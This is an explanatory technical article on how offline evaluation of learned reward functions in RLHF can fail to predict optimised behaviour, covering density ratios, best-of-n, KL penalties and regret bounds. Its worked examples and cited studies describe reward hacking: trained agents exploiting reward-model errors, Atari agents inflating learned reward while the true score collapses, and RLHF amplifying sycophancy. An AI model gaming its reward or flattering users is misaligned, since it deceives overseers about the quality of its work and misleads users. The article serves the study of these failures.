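# Coverage distributions and the gap between offline reward evaluation and optimised behaviour

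## What does an offline evaluation of a reward function measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the action, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In a board game, the rules determine the score. Nobody can write down such rules for summarising a text or answering a worried customer, so developers fit a reward function to human judgements and accept an approximation. Offline evaluation is a less expensive way to check how good that approximation is than training a system on it. Evaluators collect a fixed sample of behaviour, score it with the reward function, and compare the scores with human preferences or with a reward function that is correct by construction.

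A system later trained on the reward function may behave in ways that have little in common with the behaviour in the evaluation sample. Researchers have studied how much evidence a good score on the sample provides about the trained system, in settings from simulated robots to large language models.

### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off, and the transition is the step to the next state, as the room warms or cools. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule that picks actions: for each state it gives a probability to every possible action. Running a policy yields a trajectory, a sequence of states and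 actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

With language models most of this falls away. The policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The episode then ends, since in the standard set-up a response does not determine the next prompt, so there are no transitions to track and nothing to discount. What remains is a prompt x, a response y and a single score r(x, y). (Conversations of several turns bring the longer sequences back.)

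### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to put a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward function to their choices. The link between scores and choices was the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that is still the standard one for language models:

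P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model, usually a language model with one numerical output added, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

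The fitted scores have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every response's score changes no prediction. The formula also implies that the chance of human error approaches zero as the gap between two scores widens. Real judges sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance of a random reply. The fit is an average over the comparisons collected, so the data hardly constrain the scores where comparisons are sparse.

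In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) saw an advantage in learning the reward separately from the policy, because this separates what a system should achieve from how to achieve it. Offline evaluation depends on that separation, which lets one check whether the reward model is right without checking whether the policy is.

### Accuracy, error and correlation

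The most common test is ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. The comparisons must be held out of training. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), mostly uses sets of four responses with one right answer, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with pairs.

Human disagreement keeps attainable accuracy well below 100% when the test labels are preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports an experiment that split labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data. The labellers agreed with one another only 73% to 77% of the time. Ranking accuracy also ignores margins, so putting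 a near tie in the wrong order counts as much as scoring a disastrous response far above a good one.

When the true reward is available, one can measure average error instead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version that takes the gap between the two rewards on each transition, raises it to a power p, averages over transitions and takes the p-th root. This is the mean absolute error when p = 1, and setting p = 2 gives large errors more weight. Doubling every reward produces a large error by this measure, even though it doesn't change the best policy. Correlation avoids this problem. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever its (positive) slope and starting point. Spearman correlation does the same for the scores' ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps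 between scores. The paper's own measure, the EPIC distance, applies Pearson correlation after removing some further differences that cannot affect the best policy.

### The same reward model, two verdicts

All of these scores are averages over a distribution of transitions, or of prompts and responses, called the coverage distribution. It sets the weight each item gets in the average. The visited distribution is the distribution that a given policy produces.

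Suppose a language model has three possible answers to a factual question. The reward model gives two of them exactly the right score and the third a badly wrong one.

| Response | True reward | Reward model's score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% | 5% |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% | 5% |
| Long, confident and false | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1% | 90% |

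An evaluator who samples the model before training finds a mean absolute error of 0.02. Ranking accuracy is 96% on test comparisons that pair different responses drawn at random from that sample, and the Pearson correlation with the true reward is 0.72. On responses drawn after training, the error is 1.80, the accuracy is 3% and the correlation is −0.85, although the reward model is the same and only the weights have changed.

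The false answer has a density ratio of 90, meaning it is 90 times more likely under the trained policy than under the coverage distribution. The average score from the reward model, which is the proxy reward here, has risen from 0.8 to 1.9, while the average true reward has dropped from 0.8 to under 0.1. Overoptimisation is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward. Training on the true reward would have led to the brief answer every time, worth 1.0, so the regret is a little over 0.9.

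Most experiments move a language model from the "before" column towards the "after" column in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model alone, draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Policy gradient training changes the model: it samples responses, scores them, and shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become likelier. It usually maximises

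average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. Its unit is the nat, and in the example it comes to 3.8 nats. For best-of-n there is a formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used to put the method on the same scale. A thousand draws correspond to about 6 nats, and 60,000 to about 10.

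### Training a policy instead

If the weights that matter are those of the trained policy, the natural response is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behaviour. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, which was the usual way to judge a learned reward when they wrote.

It is expensive. Lambert reports that one extended reinforcement learning run, for the open language model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, took 21 days on 224 graphics processors, and a developer comparing twenty reward models would in principle need twenty runs. The outcome also depends on much besides the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the algorithm, the network architecture and the computing power spent among the choices that can sway the result, and points to a circularity as well: human approval trains the reward model and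 then judges the policy, so whatever fools people at one stage is likely to fool them at the other. (Held-out comparisons from the same kind of labeller share that weakness, so it does not favour offline evaluation.)

Gleave and colleagues describe two errors that can occur when a reward function is judged by the behaviour of an agent trained on it. A false negative occurs when the reward is fine but training fails to optimise it, so the reward is wrongly judged to be bad. False positives, in which a bad reward is judged to be good, are more worrying. Suppose an agent can reach states A, B and C, and the user prefers them in that order, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, so the rollout shows no problem. If the environment then changes so that A is unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. An offline comparison that included B and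 C would have revealed the mistake.

The same paper gives a subtler example in a small grid world, where two reward functions share a best route as long as every move goes where the agent intends. When the floor is slippery, the best route under one of them shifts to the top row, where the agent accepts a small penalty to stay clear of a heavily penalised cliff. Rollouts on a non-slippery floor could not have distinguished the two functions.

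A reward function may also fail to train a new policy even when the policy learned alongside it is good. In simulated robot tasks, the policy and reward model are usually trained together, with new comparisons collected as the policy improves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and trained new policies on it from a random start. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. More training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. They hypothesise that the comparisons then came overwhelmingly from good running and included little of the bad running with which every new policy begins. They saw no such trend in their small grid worlds. Gleave and colleagues had earlier found a similar failure in a maze task with a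 reward learned from demonstrations. The policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3.

These results are the best argument for the rollout method, provided that the policy is newly trained. Retraining exposed faults that the original policy's behaviour had hidden, and a ranking test on comparisons from the same narrow data would probably have missed them too. However, Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward function as a black box, including a rollout, gives information only about the transitions it visits. A rollout therefore checks the reward only on the transitions that one policy reached in one environment. Offline evaluation can cover a broader set of transitions, chosen by the evaluator, but that set may leave out the ones that a policy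 trained on the reward will reach.

The computation required still often determines how a reward function is evaluated. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the tasks are long and their states continuous, so any training takes a lot of computation and an optimal policy is intractable to compute. The paper therefore compares learned and true rewards by how similarly they rank whole trajectories, and presents counting all trajectories, not only the top-ranked ones, as a strength. This is a strength if the reward will be used in new environments, but less clearly so for predicting what one optimised policy will do, since such a policy produces mostly trajectories from the top of the learned ranking. The paper adds the condition that the evaluation set be sufficiently large and diverse.

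### A second reward model in place of people

Calculating average error or regret requires a true reward, which isn't available outside games and simulations. Christiano and colleagues could use the tasks' built-in scores. In some runs, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher built-in score. Language has no built-in score, and paying people to rate responses at every stage of training is too expensive.

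Gao and colleagues solved this by using a reward model as the ground truth. Their "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work, where it was trained on human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score throughout, without further human labelling. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally made much larger than the proxy to mimic human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture.

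This setup measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Their example of the second gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike those from the InstructGPT labellers. Gao and colleagues also warn that, because reward models correlate with one another, a proxy may match a gold model more easily than it would match people. In that case, such experiments understate the problem. They did not expect a policy to deliberately manipulate its proxy, because they judged their GPT-3 series models too weak to do so, and they advised caution in extrapolating to stronger models.

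According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all the early studies of overoptimisation share this design because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. That paper tried a more realistic variant. It trained a reward model on an existing preference data set, reaching 82.9% ranking accuracy, optimised policies against it, and used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to compare the results. The judge no longer produced the reward model's training labels, but it was still a language model rather than a person.

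## Why does optimisation lead to places the evaluation barely sampled?

An optimiser searches for responses with a high proxy reward. Some responses score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overestimates them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Selecting for a high score therefore also selects for overestimation. The reward model's errors may be rare or cancel out in an ordinary sample, but overestimates are far more common among the selected responses.

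### Noise

Gao and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution, only a fixed fraction of any extra proxy reward is real:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

Suppose the true reward and the noise both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because their variances are equal, the expected overestimation is half the score. The average error over a random sample is close to zero, but the top scorer among 10,000 responses has an expected score of about 5.4, of which 2.7 is true reward and 2.7 is overestimation. Choosing the response with the highest true reward would give an expected true reward of about 3.9.

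Independent normal noise wastes part of the search, but more search still brings more true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score eventually fell, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to failures of the reward model outside its training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and optimisation then lengthens answers beyond the point where that is true.

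### One flawed answer in 10,000

The effect is clearer when an error is rare and large. Suppose a language model answers a certain prompt acceptably 9,999 times in 10,000. The acceptable answers are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores them 0.5. The remaining answer is worth 0, but the reward model overrates some feature of it and gives it the top score of 1.

An evaluator who draws 1,000 answers has a probability of 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.90, of missing the flawed one and measuring an error of exactly zero. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the evaluator needs about 30,000 answers, and someone has to judge the true quality of each. Even then, the problem barely affects the average, since the mean absolute error over the model's whole output is 0.0001.

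Best-of-n returns the flawed answer whenever at least one of the n draws produces it. For n = 10,000, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.63. The average proxy reward rises from 0.50 to 0.82, while the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n. A response can be selected only if one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its starting probability. If the coverage distribution is the starting model's own output distribution, the density ratio is therefore also at most n.

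Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the exact probabilities in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F be the share of the starting model's output that scores no higher than a given response, and G the share that scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns that response with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. For the flawed answer, F is 1 and G is 0.9999, which gives 0.63 again. When no single response is likely, best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by roughly n × Fⁿ⁻¹. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this form in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). At n = 100, a response at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about 37 times likelier, only those at the very top become nearly 100 times likelier, and a response at the median is almost never returned.

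For 10,000 draws, the usual KL formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 8.2 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when scores do not tie and each response is so improbable that draws rarely repeat, as is often true of long texts. In this example, where all the acceptable answers tie, the true KL is 5.2 nats if ties are broken at random.

Real reward models show a similar pattern. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. They attribute the fall to reward errors in the tail of the response distribution, which an average over the starting model's responses can easily miss.

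### How a KL penalty can give way suddenly

Policy gradient training with a KL penalty reweights responses differently. For one prompt, write π₀(y) for the starting probability of response y, π(y) for its probability after training and r(y) for its proxy reward. In these symbols, the penalised reward that training maximises is the sum over all responses of

π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the best policy from this in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so giving more to one response means taking it from another. At the optimum no such transfer can help, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating the sum gives that worth as r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

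π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the starting model's distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward.

The flawed answer scores 0.5 more than the others, so optimisation multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is 148, which raises the flawed answer's probability from 0.01% to about 1.5%. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor to about 22,000 and raises the probability to 69%.

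| Optimisation | Probability of flawed answer | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.0% | 100 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% | 952 | 0.56 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% | 6,321 | 5.2 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.12% | 12 | 0.002 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 146 | 0.06 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 69% | 6,878 | 5.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.025 | 99.998% | 10,000 | 9.2 |

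The flawed answer starts at odds of about 1 to 10,000. While the exponential factor is well below 10,000 the answer stays uncommon, and soon after the factor passes 10,000 it takes over. The crossing point is at β ≈ 0.054. A developer who tolerated the 1.5% at β = 0.1 and then halved the penalty would go straight through it. (These values of β mean something only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

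The size of the overestimate matters here, whereas best-of-n depends only on the ranking. If the flawed answer had scored 0.6 instead of 1, its probability at β = 0.05 would be 0.07%, but best-of-10,000 would still return it 63% of the time.

In this example optimisation only does harm, because the acceptable answers are all equally good. Usually it improves quality at first. Gans gives a case with two common answers, each with a probability of 49%, whose true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6, and a rare third answer of quality 0.4. Their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the starting model's output, proxy reward and quality correlate at 0.88. As β falls to about 0.035, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86, because the policy drops the mediocre common answer. As β approaches zero, the policy shifts to the rare answer, which has the highest proxy reward, and average quality falls to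 0.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this limit in general terms, with the policy concentrating on the highest-reward responses that the starting model can produce at all. This restriction excludes little, since a language model normally gives almost any string some tiny probability.

The formula describes an optimum, and actual runs can stop well short of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed the reward partway through training a small language model and tracked features such as headers and length. The shift in these features levelled off at about half of what 1/β implies. A policy gradient run also has to sample the flawed answer before it can reinforce it. Their runs drew 512 responses per step, so a one-in-10,000 answer would turn up about once every 20 steps. The 69% is therefore best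 read as the optimum of the training objective, not as a forecast for a run of a given length.

### What sequences of actions add

So far each response has counted as a single action. In a task with many steps, small changes in the probability of each action can multiply into a very large change in the probability of the whole trajectory. Suppose the flawed outcome requires four particular actions in a row, and the starting policy takes each with probability 0.1. The outcome then occurs once in 10,000 episodes, as before. If training raises each probability to 0.9, it occurs in 66% of episodes. Each of the four actions has become nine times as likely, so the density ratio of the sequence is 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561. The same multiplication applies to tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one by one. If each token in a 500-token response becomes 2% more likely, the whole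 response becomes about 20,000 times as likely.

Actions also determine which states come next. The four unusual actions take the agent to a state that the evaluation sample probably never contained, and the sample will also lack the states beyond it. The reward model can only extrapolate across that whole region. If it overrates something the agent can repeat there, the error accumulates. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 0.1 at every step adds 10 to the return, which can make a long detour worthwhile.

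A more capable agent is better at finding such detours. Leike and colleagues expected higher performance to make surprising unintended behaviour more likely, but added that a more competent agent might also be better at avoiding unsafe states.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

In an early demonstration, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the researchers trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agents began by imitating human play, partly because random exploration covers a game's states poorly and gives an annotator little variety to compare. A reward model then learned from comparisons of short clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' work. In most runs, a program made these comparisons instead of people. The researchers added new clips of the current agent's play to the data throughout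 training. The full schedule of 6,800 comparisons covered less than 1% of the 50 million steps in a run.

The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the learned reward climbed while the game score collapsed, so the agents had not simply failed to learn. They were optimising the learned reward very successfully.

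On play by the original, successful agents, the learned reward had matched the true reward reasonably well in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. The match was coarser over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues think the new agents exploited rewards with imprecise timing. Such exploits did not last during normal training, because once an agent began to use one, clips of it came up for comparison and were judged worse than the alternatives. The researchers found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

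Six of the nine games showed no such collapse, so a frozen reward model does not always fail. In Atari, the damage came when the new agent got good at raising the learned reward. McKinney and colleagues later suspected a different cause for their robot, which was that its comparisons included too few examples of bad running.

These were small networks playing old video games, but the problem also occurs in language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation under reinforcement learning, under selection among sampled responses, and under direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as a mismatch between the starting model, whose replies make up the reward model's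 training data, and the policy that reinforcement learning produces. The paper argues that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Errors that better coverage does not cure

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the data behind a reward model as both finite and imperfectly labelled. These two problems need different remedies. A finite sample leaves out rare responses, so drawing more responses, or drawing them from the trained policy, can expose the reward model's errors on them. A bigger sample doesn't correct biased labels, which cause errors even on common responses, because the added labels have the same bias.

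Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the starting model's answers agree with the user while half correct the mistake. Suppose also that the reward model has learned to score agreement 0.1 higher because raters liked it. At β = 0.05, the KL-regularised optimum agrees 88% of the time. Coverage is not the problem here, because no density ratio exceeds 2 and a test of 1,000 answers would include about 500 of each kind.

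Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, and for each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Their theoretical analysis assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data, and the bias remains because it is in the raters' preferences.

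An offline test can detect such a bias more easily than a one-in-10,000 flaw, but only if its labels come from a more reliable source than the original raters, such as the known answers to Shapira and colleagues' questions.

Something similar happened in the Atari experiments when human contractors replaced the program. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. The contractors compared fresh clips of the current agent throughout, and their comparisons kept reinforcing the same preference.

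## What does a small average error guarantee about an optimised policy?

A small average error over the coverage distribution limits the average error under an optimised policy, but the limit loosens as the density ratio grows. Take a single choice, such as one response to a fixed prompt. Write D(y) for the probability of response y under the coverage distribution, π(y) for its probability under the policy, and e(y) for the size of the gap between its proxy reward and its true reward. The average error under the policy is the sum over all responses of

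π(y) × e(y) = [π(y)/D(y)] × D(y) × e(y)

The term in brackets is the density ratio. Let K be its largest value. Replacing every ratio with K can only increase the sum, so

average error under the policy ≤ K × average error under the coverage distribution

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, prove the same inequality for any power of the error, including its square. If the policy produces a response that the coverage distribution never produces, K is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing.

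The bound is exact when all the error lies on the responses with the highest density ratio. Optimisation favours overrated responses, so real cases can come close to this. In the earlier example of three answers to a factual question, all the error was on the false answer. The mean error before training was 0.02 and the density ratio was 90, so the bound is 1.80, which equals the error after training. With the one-in-10,000 flaw, the mean error is 0.0001. For best-of-10,000, K is at most 10,000, so the bound is 1.0, while the actual error is 0.63.

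An evaluator can only measure the average error on a finite sample from the coverage distribution. Suppose an answer's error is at most 1, and the evaluator finds no errors in m answers. Flawed answers could still make up 3/m of the model's output, since a sample of that size would miss them about 5% of the time. Best-of-n could raise the average error to 3n/m. To be 95% confident that the error stays below 0.1, the evaluator needs 3,000 flawless answers for best-of-100 and 300,000 for best-of-10,000.

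### Squared error and chi-squared divergence

K depends on a single extreme response, even if the policy hardly ever gives it. A second bound averages the density ratio instead. It uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Applied to the density ratio and the error, with all averages over the coverage distribution, this gives

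average error under the policy ≤ √(mean squared density ratio) × √(mean squared error)

The mean squared density ratio equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the coverage distribution. It also equals the density ratio averaged over the policy's responses, because D(y) × [π(y)/D(y)]² = π(y) × [π(y)/D(y)]. That average cannot exceed the maximum density ratio, so the mean squared density ratio is at most K.

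The mean squared ratio can be far smaller than K. Suppose a policy gives a particular response once in 10,000 times, the coverage distribution gives it once in a billion, and the two otherwise agree. K is then 100,000, but the mean squared ratio is about 11. If the root mean squared error under the coverage distribution is 0.01, the average error under the policy is at most about 0.033.

In exchange, the evaluator must use squared errors, which give more weight to a rare, large mistake. The one-in-10,000 flaw has a mean absolute error of 0.0001 but a root mean squared error of 0.01. Under best-of-10,000, χ² is about 4,000 and the bound is 0.63, again almost exactly the actual error.

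Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar result for correlation. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under a starting policy, and assume it is positive. Measure each reward's gain over the starting policy in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.72, the proxy reward gains 3.9 standard deviations and χ² is 80. With these values, the theorem guarantees only that the average true reward stays above −0.04. This bound is uninformative because no answer has a true reward below 0. The actual average after training was 0.075.

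### Why regret depends on two policies

The bounds so far concern the error under one policy. Regret compares two, the policy that is best for the true reward and the one that is best for the proxy. Call them the ideal policy and the trained policy. The regret is the sum of three differences:

- the ideal policy's true reward minus its proxy reward
- the ideal policy's proxy reward minus the trained policy's proxy reward
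- the trained policy's proxy reward minus its true reward

The middle difference cannot be positive, because the trained policy maximises the proxy reward. The regret is therefore at most the average error under the ideal policy plus the average error under the trained policy. If K covers both policies, this sum is at most 2K times the average error under the coverage distribution.

The flawed answer causes an overestimate that the trained policy exploits. Now suppose the rare answer is instead excellent, worth 1, and the reward model scores it 0. The mean error is still 0.0001. The trained policy avoids the excellent answer and gives the ordinary ones, which the reward model scores correctly, so the error under the trained policy is zero, but the regret is 0.5. Someone who examined only the trained policy's output would find every score correct and would not discover that the policy was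 avoiding a better answer.

Huang and colleagues proved that a cleverer way of selecting responses cannot remove this dependence on coverage. Let C be the average density ratio of the good policy that one hopes to match. For any selection method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

With C = 10,000 and a root mean squared error of 0.01, this is 0.25. For best-of-n, n must also be large enough to find a good response and small enough to avoid the reward model's errors. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their upper bound on its regret is C/n + √(n × mean squared error). The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. They also constructed problems on which the regret grows like the second term.

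Some errors do no harm, such as a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds regret using only the error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error. An evaluator who skips this step may reject a reward model that ranks responses perfectly.

### Sequences and the EPIC bound

In a task with many steps, the same argument applies to each step. At every step, the average error under a policy is at most K times the average error under the coverage distribution. Later steps count for less, so the total is multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this factor is 100. The proof by Gleave and colleagues then doubles the result, because regret involves two policies:

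regret ≤ 2K/(1 − γ) × average error under the coverage distribution

K here compares single transitions, and comparing whole trajectories can give a much larger ratio. Jiang and Xie describe a task with one state and two actions, where the data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the same action makes its 20-step trajectory about a million times more likely than it is in the data, but makes no single action more than twice as likely. An evaluator who can check the reward for each step therefore needs far less coverage than one who can check only whole trajectories. Reward models for language usually score whole responses, so the relevant density ratio is that of the whole response.

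Whole-trajectory labels also carry less information than per-step labels. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learning a policy from a fixed set of trajectories of H steps. Keeping regret below a given level takes about H times as many trajectories with one label per trajectory as with a label for every step. They proved that this increase is unavoidable, using tasks in which the best policy makes no action more than twice as likely as it is in the data.

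Gleave and colleagues' main theorem, numbered 4.9 in their paper, replaces the average error with their EPIC distance. For a task with finitely many states and actions,

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 × K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- R_A is the true reward and R_B is the proxy reward.
- π_A is an optimal policy for R_A, and π_B is an optimal policy for R_B.
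- G_A(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π, counted in true reward. The left-hand side is therefore the regret.
- K is a number large enough that neither policy, at any time step, makes any transition more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does.
- ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward.
- D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) is √((1 − ρ)/2). Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards over the coverage distribution, after an adjustment that removes differences which cannot affect the best policy. The distance runs from 0 to 1.
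- γ is the discount factor.

The 16 is the product of factors from three steps of the proof. Comparing two policies gives a factor of 2, converting the EPIC distance into an average error gives another 2, and undoing the adjustment gives 4.

Because K is finite, the regret goes to zero as the distance does, but how small the distance must be depends on K. With S states and A actions there are S²A conceivable transitions, so a uniform coverage distribution gives each a probability of 1/(S²A). A policy may make one of them with certainty at some step, so K can reach S²A, which is ten million for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

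Suppose also that γ = 0.99 and that every true reward is either +1 or −1. The regret then cannot exceed 200. A correlation of 0.98 gives an EPIC distance of 0.1, at which the theorem's upper bound on regret is 1.6 billion. The bound falls below 200 only when the distance is below about 0.00000001, which requires a correlation within about 3 parts in 10¹⁶ of 1.

Leaving out impossible transitions lowers K. If each action in each state leads to only one next state, only 10,000 transitions are possible, and K falls to 10,000. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of the plausible transitions for this reason. The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles what the two optimal policies do. However, they point out that computing those policies is often intractable, and an evaluator who could compute them would have less need of an offline test.

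Such bounds are also only upper bounds on regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum amount of regret in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so optimising even a terrible reward function causes no regret.

### Identical scores, opposite results

When the density ratio is infinite, the bounds guarantee nothing. One might hope that a better statistic, computed from the same sample, would succeed where average error fails. An argument with four premises shows that it cannot:

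1. The evaluator knows the true reward only for responses in the sample.
2. The optimised policy can reach responses outside the sample.
3. Nothing ties the rewards of those responses to the rewards in the sample.
4. The optimiser finds an unsampled response if the proxy scores it highest.

Suppose two reward models agree on every sampled response but differ on an unsampled response whose true value is 0. The first model scores it 0, and the second scores it above every other response. Ranking accuracy, average error, correlation and any other statistic computed from the sampled responses must be the same for both models. However, a policy trained on the second model gives the bad response as often as it can, while a policy trained on the first has no incentive to give it.

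Laidlaw and colleagues report something close to this in a traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers. The true reward was for shorter commutes, and the proxy was average speed. The two were clearly correlated under a policy modelled on human driving. Cars optimised for the proxy blocked the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The penalty for commuting time rose about 25-fold. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on their driving could not have revealed this difference between the two rewards.

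The same happened in their four other settings (pandemic control, insulin dosing, a language model and a small grid world). In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, but unrestrained optimisation produced a policy with a lower true reward than the starting one. Most of these settings came from earlier work on reward hacking, so they show that the premises can be true at the same time, but not how often they are. In six of the nine Atari games described earlier, training on a frozen reward model caused no such collapse.

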